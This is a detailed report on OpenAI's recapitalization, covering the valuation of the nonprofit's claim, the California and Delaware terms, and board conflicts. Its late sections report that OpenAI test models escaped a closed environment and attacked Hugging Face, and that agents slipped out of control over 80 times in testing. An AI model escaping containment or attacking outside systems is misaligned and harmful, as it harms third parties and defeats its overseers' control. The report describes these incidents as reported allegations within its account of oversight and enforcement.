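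| 30% | 43% | 1% |
| 50% | 66% | 19% |
| 70% | 82% | 49% |

The nonprofit received about 31 percent, made up of 26 percent in shares and a warrant worth about 5 percent at the year-end valuation. If the caps were fixed, that was too little in every row. If they were growing, it was generous at the two lower volatilities and too little at 70 percent volatility.

The price the charity received looks worse if the caps on investors' profits had a smaller total. If the caps started at $265 billion and grew by 20 percent a year, the charity's old claim would have been worth about 40 percent of the company at a volatility of 50 percent. On these numbers underpayment seems more likely than not, but the formula is crude. It gives a lot of weight to very large outcomes and treats decades of profit payments as one lump sum. It also starts from a $500 billion valuation, at which investors bought shares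 when they already expected the caps to be removed.

### The case that the charity got too little

Mowshowitz argued shortly before the closing that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, Transformer reported. His estimate combined a payment for control, which he valued at 20 to 40 percent of the company, with a payment for the profits above the caps. The Foundation ended up keeping much of its control.

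After the closing, Mowshowitz put the loss at more than $250 billion and thought $500 billion was plausible, though he left "the full calculation to others". The higher figure is roughly what the simple comparison gives for a company worth $1 trillion with $272 billion of capped claims. The old claim would be worth $728 billion and the new shares $260 billion, a difference of $468 billion. At the closing valuation of $500 billion, the same method gives a loss of about $98 billion. His estimate therefore depends on OpenAI's later growth. That is reasonable for a claim on future profits, but nobody could have collected that amount in October 2025.

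He also suspected that Microsoft had received some of the charity's shares. Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5 percent without the recent funding rounds, and giving 26 percent of the company to the nonprofit should have cut that to 24 percent, but Microsoft ended up with 27 percent. His argument holds only if the 32.5 percent excluded the nonprofit's interest. If it included that interest, dilution from the funding rounds would explain the fall to 27 percent.

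Other critics looked at much larger outcomes. Obsolete used work by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, to describe a scenario in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old terms, Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent of that and the nonprofit most of it, while a 26 percent stake would be worth about $8 trillion. Mowshowitz also thinks the charity lost out, but he called this calculation "deeply silly", partly because each extra dollar of profit matters less at that scale. He still agreed that most of OpenAI's possible future profits lie in outcomes where it earns more than $1 trillion.

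Lovely also makes a simpler argument. The caps limit investors' returns only if OpenAI does extremely well, so investors had little reason to fight them unless they thought that might happen. This is partly persuasive, but investors could have had other reasons to fight them. Shares with individually negotiated limits are hard to price, and would be even harder to list on a stock exchange.

The dollar value of the Foundation's stake doesn't show whether the charity was fairly paid either. In late 2024, Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* cited reports that the nonprofit would receive shares worth about $37.5 billion. That was 24 percent of OpenAI, which was then valued at $157 billion, and the nonprofit eventually got 26 percent. Most of the increase to $130 billion came from the rise in OpenAI's valuation. The final terms were still much better for the charity, because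 the 2024 plan would have ended its control of OpenAI, and reports in January 2025 had suggested a stake as low as 9 percent.

Experts disagreed widely at the time. Transformer found that valuation specialists couldn't say whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. Rose Chan Loui, director of the nonprofit law program at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed to a tax filing in which OpenAI reported no "controlled entities". She thought this probably meant the nonprofit was entitled to no more than half of future profits, which would have limited its economic claim to half the company, or $78.5 billion. Such a limit is hard to reconcile with a right to all profits above the caps, unless the filing reflected only how OpenAI would divide its earlier profits.

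### Musk's offer

In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's interest in OpenAI. The offer was about three times the value press reports had given for the nonprofit's planned stake a month earlier. The petition to California's attorney general cited the offer as evidence of what the charity's assets were worth.

The offer supports quite different conclusions depending on which valuation it is compared with. It was 62 percent of OpenAI's last completed valuation, $157 billion, but only 29 percent of the $340 billion that investors were reportedly discussing. At the closing valuation of $500 billion, those percentages would give the charity $310 billion or $143 billion. The lower figure is less than the shares and warrant were worth together at the end of 2025.

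Musk's group was also bidding for control, which the Foundation did not sell. OpenAI argued that this made the offer irrelevant, and called it a sham by a competitor who wanted to disrupt its fundraising. Musk owned a rival company, xAI, and might have paid extra to take over or slow down a competitor. He could also name a high price at little risk if he expected OpenAI to refuse. The offer is decent evidence that $30 billion was too low, but weak evidence about whether 26 percent was enough. A jury later rejected Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

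### Who checked the price

Delaware's attorney general hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, as an independent financial adviser. The Delaware Department of Justice listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among the aims of its review. According to 80,000 Hours, California also hired its own financial advisers. The advisers' involvement is the best evidence in OpenAI's favor, because they worked for officials whose job was to protect the charity, and they could presumably see the contracts that outsiders have had to guess at.

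Neither state seems to have published its advisers' figures, however, and the Delaware announcement gives no value for what the nonprofit gave up. A decision not to object also doesn't mean the charity got the best price available. An official might accept a price at the low end of a reasonable range in exchange for stronger control rights, or to avoid a long lawsuit against a well-funded company.

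In California, the nonprofit's own board stated in the memorandum of understanding that the exchange was fair, according to Mowshowitz's paraphrase, and the attorney general relied on OpenAI's statements. Neither the 2019 valuation nor any conclusions from the independent advisers OpenAI had promised seem to be public. Loui worried in 2024 that the board would not bargain hard, because the directors most inclined to protect the nonprofit's purpose had left.

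The published valuations, from the $100 billion that Taylor promised to the $167 billion in the Foundation's tax filing, all describe what the charity received. To judge whether the price was fair, an outsider would also need the total of the capped claims, the rule for how they grew, and the advisers' estimate of what the residual claim was worth.

### Would investors have paid for OpenAI with the caps in place?

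OpenAI's main defense is that the old claim was worth less than it looked. A right to profits above $1 trillion is worth nothing if the company can't raise enough money to earn them. OpenAI told California that many potential investors had declined to invest in recent funding rounds because it could not offer them ordinary shares, and that those who did invest had made it a condition that the company restructure. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post went further, arguing that if OpenAI couldn't become a normal company, all of it would be worth less than the foundation's 26 percent stake.

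Transformer reported that investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could demand it back with 9 percent interest if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. But they would have received about $7.8 billion for an investment worth about $21 billion at the closing valuation. Obsolete put the total that investors could have reclaimed at $26.6 billion, or about 5 percent of the company's value. Repaying that would have hurt OpenAI, which was losing money, but new investors might have been willing to cover it. The larger danger was that OpenAI would be unable to raise the hundreds of billions it wanted next.

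Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that the caps were an obstacle. In Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* he described a hundredfold return as "almost infinite". His point holds for the first investors, but by 2025 nobody was offering a cap that high. With a sevenfold cap like Microsoft's, someone who invested at a valuation of $500 billion would stop gaining once the company was worth about $3.5 trillion. Venture investors count on a few huge successes to pay for many failures, so they might well have refused such terms or demanded a much lower price.

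That explains why OpenAI needed to offer uncapped shares to new investors but, as Mowshowitz points out, not why old investors needed them too. Suppose OpenAI had sold new investors 20 percent of the company without caps and kept the $1 trillion of capped claims as they were. The nonprofit would have received 80 percent of the company's value, less $1 trillion. If the company were worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $3 trillion, more than twice the value of a 26 percent stake. At $50 trillion, it would get $39 trillion, three times the value of that stake.

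Microsoft's case shows how much an existing investor could gain. Under the terms reported in 2023, it could have received at most $105 billion, spread over many years. If its $92 billion profit cap had already risen by 20 percent in 2025, that maximum would have been $123 billion. At closing, it held shares worth $135 billion, with no upper limit on their value.

But OpenAI could not have left Microsoft's terms as they were. Holmes, Drew and Koehn reported in *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI's Future Profits* that Microsoft could veto changes to its profit rights, and that its large claim on future profits lowered the value of newer investors' shares. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement and had to offer something for it. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Some of the value the charity lost may therefore have gone toward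 concessions that helped the whole company and so raised the value of the charity's own shares.

The option calculation, though rough, suggests that the fundraising argument justifies the exchange if keeping the caps would have cut OpenAI's value by nearly half. The 31 percent that the charity received was worth about $155 billion at closing, when OpenAI was valued at $500 billion. Assuming fixed caps of $1 trillion and a volatility of 50 percent, the charity's old claim would have been worth the same amount if OpenAI had been worth about $280 billion without the exchange. A loss that large is possible, but market prices can't confirm it, because investors had been buying since October 2024 on the understanding that the caps would go.

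## What the attorneys general required, and who can enforce it

The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the recapitalization go ahead in return for commitments that mostly concern control and safety. They did not require the Foundation to keep a particular percentage of the company or give away a particular amount. Only the two attorneys general can enforce the commitments on the public's behalf, so everyone else has to ask them to act.

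### Why two states had a say

If directors misuse a company's money, its shareholders can sue. A charity has no shareholders, and the people it is meant to help are usually too many and too scattered to watch over it. State law therefore gives that job to the attorney general.

OpenAI came under two attorneys general. Delaware's, Jennings, represents OpenAI's beneficiaries because it is incorporated there. Those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", though only Delaware voters elect her. California's, Bonta, has authority because OpenAI does business and holds assets in the state. California's charity-supervision law makes him primarily responsible for protecting charitable assets there, even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere.

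California's terms are in the memorandum of understanding (MOU) that its Attorney General signed with the nonprofit. The company is not a party, so the charity that controls it made the promises about the company's conduct. A deputy general counsel of the operating business signed for the charity.

### California's terms

**Control (paragraphs 2 and 7).** The Class N stock lets the Foundation's board appoint and remove the company's directors, but only the power to appoint is exclusive. Not For Private Gain reported that a two-thirds vote of the company's shareholders can also remove directors, although the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

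If each ordinary share carries one vote, the Foundation's stake of about 23 percent is too small to block such a vote. To win without the Foundation, the other holders would need about 87 percent of their combined votes. They couldn't reach that without Microsoft, whose stake should now be about 24 percent. If the vote passed, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

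- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change the part of its charter that states its mission
- sell itself or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N stock for harm.

This list doesn't let the Foundation veto the sale of ordinary shares that carry no vote on directors, so it offers little protection against dilution. It also doesn't cover dividends, executive pay, prices or most large contracts. The Foundation can influence those matters mainly by choosing directors.

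**Mission (paragraphs 3 to 6).** The company's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's. The Foundation's directors owe duties to the nonprofit, the mission and its public beneficiaries, and they must make sure the nonprofit carries out its charitable purpose. Delaware law already imposed such duties, but California can now also enforce them as terms of an agreement.

The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the principles it will use to carry out the mission. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but pointed out that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

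**Safety (paragraphs 8 to 11).** On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, rather than balancing it against shareholders' financial interests as they otherwise would.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's first chair is Zico Kolter. The chair must sit on the Foundation's board and cannot sit on the company's, but can attend the company's board meetings and see its papers.

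Outsiders can't easily tell how far these powers reach, because the MOU doesn't define "safety and security" and the committee's authority comes from a September 2024 board document that OpenAI hasn't published. Not For Private Gain regretted that the mission-only rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying. The rule also doesn't mention prices, pay or dividends, so directors may still weigh shareholders' returns against the mission in most decisions about who profits from the company.

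**Staff and technology (paragraph 13).** The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and AI models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's consent. This could be valuable to a charity that funds medical research, since running advanced models at large scale is expensive. But the MOU sets no minimum level of support, and any access to research and intellectual property must preserve their value.

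**Directors (paragraphs 14 to 16 and 21).** Within a year of the recapitalization, at least one Foundation director besides the SSC's chair had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers on their duties to each.

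**Reports and notice (paragraphs 17 to 20).** At least once a year, the company must publish a report that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available to meet it four times a year.

The Foundation must also give at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days start only once the notice is complete. Bonta can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The MOU gives him no veto, so he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court to stop a change.

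**Reliance and disputes (paragraphs 22, 24, 27 and 28).** Bonta agreed not to object on the basis that OpenAI's statements were true, including the one that the price was fair, and that it had left out no material facts. He reserved all his rights, and he would have grounds to reopen the matter if OpenAI had misled him. Undoing the exchange would be much harder now that new investors have put in more than $100 billion.

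Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The MOU has no end date, and neither party can terminate it alone. It doesn't list penalties for a breach, so a court would have to decide them.

### How Delaware's terms compare

The Delaware Department of Justice listed eight commitments that Jennings secured as a condition of her Statement of No Objection. They overlap heavily with California's, and the two offices coordinated their reviews. The full statement may go further than the published list.

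| Subject | California's MOU | Delaware's published list |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of company directors | Foundation appoints and can remove | Same |
| Vetoes | Six | None listed |
| Mission | Identical for both bodies | Same |
| Safety | Mission-only rule; SSC can halt releases | Same |
| Staff and technology | Free, and the Foundation settles disagreements | Access, with no mention of price |
| Separate directors | SSC chair and "at least one current NFP director" | At least two, including the SSC chair |
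| Public reports and regular meetings | Yearly report; meetings two and four times a year | None listed |
| Notice of changes | 21 days, for four kinds of change | Advance notice of significant governance changes |
| Headquarters | Stay in California | None listed |

Each attorney general also has local voters, as California's interest in the headquarters shows. The MOU's opening pages mention jobs, office space and tax revenue in the state, which have little to do with humanity as a whole.

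### What the terms leave out

Neither the 26 percent stake nor the warrant appears in the MOU, which doesn't require the Foundation to hold a minimum percentage of the company. The Foundation's control rights depend on the Class N stock, so dilution or sales could reduce its ordinary shares to 5 percent of the company without breaching the MOU. A sale of ordinary shares is not among the four changes that require notice, though other charity rules might require notice of a sale.

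The MOU also sets no minimum payout. It omits the $25 billion that OpenAI promised for health and AI resilience, so California has no deadline to enforce. If the Foundation gave away $1 billion a year, about a third of 1 percent of its shares' value at the November 2026 price, it would take 25 years to meet the pledge. Giving at that rate would break none of the MOU's numbered terms, though federal payout rules are a separate matter.

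The public has no say in the grants. The MOU doesn't provide for public consultation, seats for beneficiaries on the Foundation's board, or a rule about which countries or groups should receive money. The yearly report has to cover the company's progress toward the mission, but the MOU doesn't require similar reporting on the Foundation's spending.

Bonta could still argue that directors who hoarded the money were failing to carry out the charitable purpose. But courts usually give directors wide discretion over how and when to spend, and a general duty is harder to enforce than a fixed spending requirement.

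Under paragraph 2, the Foundation's board also decides whether to give up the Class N stock, which would end the Foundation's power to appoint directors and its six vetoes. As the MOU is worded, the SSC's contract and the free services wouldn't depend on that stock, so they might survive. Giving up the stock would presumably count as a change of control, which would give Bonta 21 days to respond. If the Foundation gave up the stock for too little, he or Jennings could sue its directors for breach of duty, but the board doesn't need either's approval in advance.

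### The first year of compliance

The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline for a second separate director. Christiano led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021, and now advises a US government center that evaluates AI models. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. By late October, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company, he and Kolter were the only ones of the Foundation's 11 directors who didn't also sit on the company's board.

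That clearly meets Delaware's published condition. California's is less clear, because the MOU calls for "at least one current NFP director" and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it. If "current" refers to October 2025, one of the directors serving then should have left the company's board by now. If it refers to anyone on the Foundation's board at the deadline, Christiano qualifies. The scorecard counts the requirement as met, though it accuses OpenAI of doing the bare minimum.

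The stricter reading would have made little difference to the overlap between the two boards. Nine of 11 directors now sit on both. If OpenAI had moved an existing director off the company's board instead of recruiting Christiano, eight of 10 would sit on both.

Not For Private Gain (2026) wrote in September that the first yearly mission report was due soon, and asked for eight disclosures, including how OpenAI defines "safety and security", what staff the SSC has, and whether the Foundation's powers would survive a stock market listing. The MOU gives no date for the first report, but the first year after closing ended on 28 October 2026. It is unclear whether the company has published the report.

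Some evidence suggests that the SSC has used its powers. Kolter testified in the spring of 2026 that it had formally asked for delays to two models, and that other releases had been delayed because the committee wanted more information. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging, but it found no public sign that the committee had any staff of its own.

A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Not For Private Gain couldn't tell whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation.

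### California goes to court

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack in August. In late September he served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He announced a lawsuit in mid-November.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation and the company as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public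 information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are accurate, the regular meetings under the MOU did not give Bonta the information he wanted, and he had to resort to subpoenas and a lawsuit.

The suit shows that California is willing to take OpenAI to court, but it is weaker evidence that the state will police the charity's finances. Bonta brought it under unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which also apply to ordinary businesses. It concerns the safety of OpenAI's testing, which the MOU covers in the most detail, not how the Foundation uses its wealth.

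Penalties would also be an awkward remedy, because a fine on the Foundation would come out of charitable assets, and a fine on the company would reduce the value of the Foundation's shares. An injunction, which orders a defendant to change its conduct, would avoid most of that problem.

### Who else can sue

The Foundation can enforce its own contracts and vetoes against the company. But most of its directors also sit on the company's board, so outsiders can't count on them to sue it.

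While the company is private, shareholders can sue under Delaware's public benefit corporation law only if they hold at least 2 percent of its stock, or $25 billion worth at the November 2026 valuation. The Foundation, Microsoft and SoftBank hold that much, but most other investors probably don't.

A stock market listing would allow far more shareholders to sue, because a holding worth $2 million would then be enough. Many pension funds and some wealthy individuals could meet that threshold. They would also have a stronger case if the suit were about safety, since the mission-only rule is part of the company's certificate of incorporation. But such a suit would challenge how the company's directors made their decisions, so it couldn't force the Foundation to make grants.

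Members of the public can petition the attorneys general. About 60 groups petitioned Bonta to act in April 2025, a formal step that obliged him to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025), but not to agree.

In May 2026, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the company lists its shares, and to check whether the Foundation was complying with the MOU, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition also said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had withheld important facts while seeking Bonta's approval. Such an omission would matter legally because his decision depended on full disclosure, but the coalition cannot make him investigate.

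### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce the charity's purpose through a private lawsuit. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of turning a charity into a moneymaking business. He sued for breach of charitable trust, meaning misuse of money given for a charitable purpose, and for unjust enrichment.

A donor usually can't sue a charity just because he dislikes how it used his gift. Musk's trust claim therefore depended on showing that his money came with a purpose specific enough to create a trust. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that OpenAI's lawyers argued it came with no such purpose. They also pointed to the nonprofit's stake, then worth roughly $200 billion, as evidence that the charity had done well.

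The three-week trial took place in Oakland in April and May 2026. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its obligations as a charity (Fortune, 2026).

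OpenAI won the case, but Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust" and that he believed the evidence on it was strong. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has. DW reported that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact, and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer.

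Even a successful appeal might settle only the question of timing. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues more broadly that private individuals can't be relied on to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Musk was unusually well placed to sue in some respects, as a founder and large donor who could pay for years of litigation. But he also owned a competitor, which made it easy for OpenAI to question his motives. Someone with neither a donation nor a shareholding would have had a weaker case.

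### Are the terms too weak?

Critics object most to the overlap between the two boards. In San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, said there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Orson Aguilar, also of the coalition, argued that the business still influenced the nonprofit that was supposed to oversee it. If he is right, most of the MOU's protections are weaker than they look, because they rely on the Foundation's directors to use them.

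The coalition wanted OpenAI's charitable assets to go to an independent nonprofit. It cites the precedent of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. An independent owner would have had less reason to protect the company and more freedom to sell the shares and spend the money. But unless it also received the Class N stock, it would have had no control over the company's safety decisions. People who care most about spreading the money may therefore want something different from the charity than people who care most about restraining the company.

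The day after the deal closed, Marc Toberoff, then Elon Musk's lead lawyer, said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

Bonta's defense, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), is that his office investigated for a year and a half and negotiated extensively to win concessions. He said the concessions ensured that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, put safety first and stay in California. He also promised to keep "a close eye" on the company. Jennings stressed that the nonprofit had kept control and that safety would take priority. On enforcement, Not For Private Gain quotes her as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

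Their case is strong if the result is compared with OpenAI's plan of December 2024, which would have left the attorneys general with almost no authority over the business. Not For Private Gain, which had opposed that plan, called the result a substantial improvement. It even said oversight might be more active than before 2025, because the states now have specific terms to check and regular meetings where they can ask about them.

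Under OpenAI's earlier structure, the nonprofit's mission took priority over profit in every decision, but it now does so only in decisions about safety and security. Of Bonta's claims, the one about charitable assets is the hardest to support from the MOU, which adds little on spending to the duties that OpenAI's directors already had.

The attorneys general could have rejected the deal and sued, but they might have lost, or spent years in court without a ruling on the main question. They may reasonably have preferred enforceable safety terms to that risk. It is harder to see why they couldn't also have asked for a minimum payout or a deadline for the $25 billion, since OpenAI had already announced the sum and was keen to close. Without such terms, how much reaches the public depends mainly on the Foundation's directors and on how closely the two elected attorneys general and their successors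 watch them.

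## How to find out who decides

The Foundation's board makes three decisions that affect who gains from its stake: who sits on the company's board, what happens to the Foundation's shares, and which causes receive its money. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors are also directors of the company, so the same people would be on both sides of most disputes between the two. There is some evidence that the Foundation's board restrains the company on safety, but hardly any that it bargains with the company over money.

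### Three powers, one board

A charity could let one group choose the company's directors, hire another to manage its investments and ask an outside panel to award its grants. The Foundation's board is responsible for all three, although staff design the grant programs.

Aguilar and Bracy point out that the Foundation could later sell all its shares and still choose the company's directors through its Class N stock. It would then control OpenAI but, apart from its warrant, would not gain or lose when the share price moved. That might make the Foundation's directors more willing to put safety before profit, but they would also have less reason to care whether the company was well run.

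### The eleven directors

OpenAI's page on its structure names only eight directors because it predates three appointments in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, who runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the US financial company BNY, joined both boards in July. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September. The backgrounds below come mainly from Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), and the business ties from Not For Private Gain, which compiled its list just before Christiano's appointment.

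| Director | Background | On the company's board? | Business tie to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Yes | Invests in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences |
| Adam D'Angelo | Former chief technology officer of Facebook | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
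| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founder of Global Infrastructure Partners | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund |
| David Vélez | Founder of Nubank | Yes | Nubank is a customer |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | Yes | BNY is a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Yes | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Former head of the US National Security Agency | Yes | None listed |
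| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | Machine-learning professor, chair of the SSC | Observer only | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | Observer only | Says he owns no OpenAI shares |

Press reports can mislead on these details. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that Christiano was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation says he has no vote at the company. There seem to have been no later changes, since none of the five announcements listed above Christiano's on *Nyheder*, the Danish version of the Foundation's news page, is about a new director.

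### How directors get their seats

The Foundation has no shareholders to elect its board, so the directors choose their colleagues and successors. Altman is a director, so he has a vote on who joins the board that supervises him. *Non-profit motives*, an article from November 2023, reported that a majority of directors could add or remove members, and that the board was "answerable only to itself". If that rule still applies, six of the eleven directors are enough to do this. The nine shared directors could outvote Kolter and Christiano, or remove them, though the agreements with California and Delaware would require the board to replace them with people who served only the Foundation.

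The July appointments suggest the company's needs weigh heavily in these choices. In the announcement, Taylor said the two bankers' experience would be invaluable "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world". The Foundation also mentioned their philanthropy, including Vélez's work on education in Latin America and Vince's seat on a hospital board. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked the appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Experience of running large listed companies is useful for a listing, but it is less obviously what a charity needs when deciding how to spend large sums for the public's benefit.

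### What the business ties mean

Not For Private Gain lists business ties for six of the nine shared directors. The other five members of the Foundation's board are one vote short of a majority.

California requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. OpenAI describes everyone on its list of eight except Altman as independent, including Taylor and D'Angelo. If a business tie disqualified a director, only three of the company's nine directors would be independent. Not For Private Gain therefore rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the requirement. It accepts that OpenAI complies under a narrow definition of independence, because Altman is the only director who works for the company.

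The ties create different incentives. A customer would want OpenAI to keep its prices low, and an investor in data centers would want it to spend heavily on computing. Low prices and heavy spending would both reduce the profits the Foundation shares in. Altman owns no OpenAI shares, according to Inside Philanthropy, so a higher share price doesn't directly make him richer. But he could gain if OpenAI bought electricity from a company he had invested in.

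Each of these directors has a reason to stay on good terms with the managers they supervise. That reason is probably stronger for Taylor, whose start-up builds its products on OpenAI's models, than for Vince, whose bank could use another supplier.

Two kinds of document should eventually provide more information about the directors. The Foundation has to report on its yearly tax return how many of its directors are independent and certain business dealings with them. If the company lists its shares, it will have to disclose in its prospectus how many shares each director owns and how much it pays them.

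### The staff

Directors of a large charity rarely pick individual grants from scratch, so the people who run its programs have a good deal of influence. In March 2026 Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, named five senior staff. Three had worked for OpenAI:

- Wojciech Zaremba, one of its co-founders, heads the AI resilience program.
- Anna Makanju, previously its vice president of global impact, leads work to help nonprofits use AI.
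- Jeff Arnold, an early member of OpenAI who has also held senior jobs at Oracle and Dropbox, is director of operations.

The other two came from outside. Jacob Trefethen, who heads the life sciences program, had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving. Robert Kaiden, the chief financial officer, had worked at Deloitte and Twitter.

Taylor also wrote that the board was looking for an executive director. Not For Private Gain reported that the post was still empty in September, and the Foundation's news page doesn't list an appointment. An executive director from outside OpenAI would give the charity a full-time leader who doesn't also help run the company. Until it has one, its most senior decision-makers are part-time directors, most of whom also have duties to the company.

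Zaremba's position shows how a conflict of interest could arise in ordinary grantmaking. His program will pay for independent testing of AI models, and good testing might reveal embarrassing problems in the products of OpenAI, which he helped found. In November 2025, before he took the job, Not For Private Gain warned that the Foundation might avoid funding such work and might favor job training that taught people to use ChatGPT. It is unclear whether Zaremba, Makanju and Arnold still own OpenAI shares, as former employees often do.

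There is still a good case for hiring them. Few people understand advanced AI well, and many of those who do have worked at one of the leading companies. Inside Philanthropy reported that Zaremba has publicly urged rival companies to test one another's models. Not For Private Gain called his and Trefethen's appointments promising.

It was more concerned about the Foundation's choice to become a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft also became founding partners, apparently using money from their businesses. If OpenAI's company would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's money saved the company an expense and added nothing to what workers received.

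### Who can remove whom

According to some accounts, including Transformer's in October 2025, only the Foundation can appoint or remove the company's directors. The California Attorney General and the Delaware Department of Justice use the word "sole" only for the power to appoint. The other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board (three of its nine directors) in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote (see the previous section).

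Not For Private Gain raises the concern that investors could use this power against directors who seemed too devoted to the mission. Investors would gain little if the Foundation's board, which would choose the replacements, were determined to appoint equally devoted directors. The power matters more as a warning to individual directors who want to keep their seats.

The rule for dismissing the chief executive may matter more in practice. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an item in the newsletter Shopifreaks, relays court documents from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. Under bylaws adopted in October 2025, dismissing the chief executive takes the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The company now has eight non-employee directors, so dismissing Altman would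 take six votes, and three directors could block it.

This weakens the Foundation in a central part of its job. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important responsibility of a nonprofit's board.

The Foundation may have a way around the two-thirds rule, because it can replace the company's directors at any time. If only four of the eight non-employee directors wanted a new chief executive, they would be two votes short on the company's board. With Kolter and Christiano's support, they would have six of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board. If a simple majority is enough there, they could replace the company directors who disagreed, and the new board could then dismiss Altman. Kolter and Christiano could therefore decide a close dispute, although this would mean publicly overturning the company's board.

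### A conflict over new shares

Suppose the company wants to sell $50 billion of new shares to a chip supplier for 20 percent less than other investors would pay. The nine shared directors approve the sale because the supplier promises scarce chips. At the November 2026 valuation, the discount would cost the Foundation about $2.7 billion.

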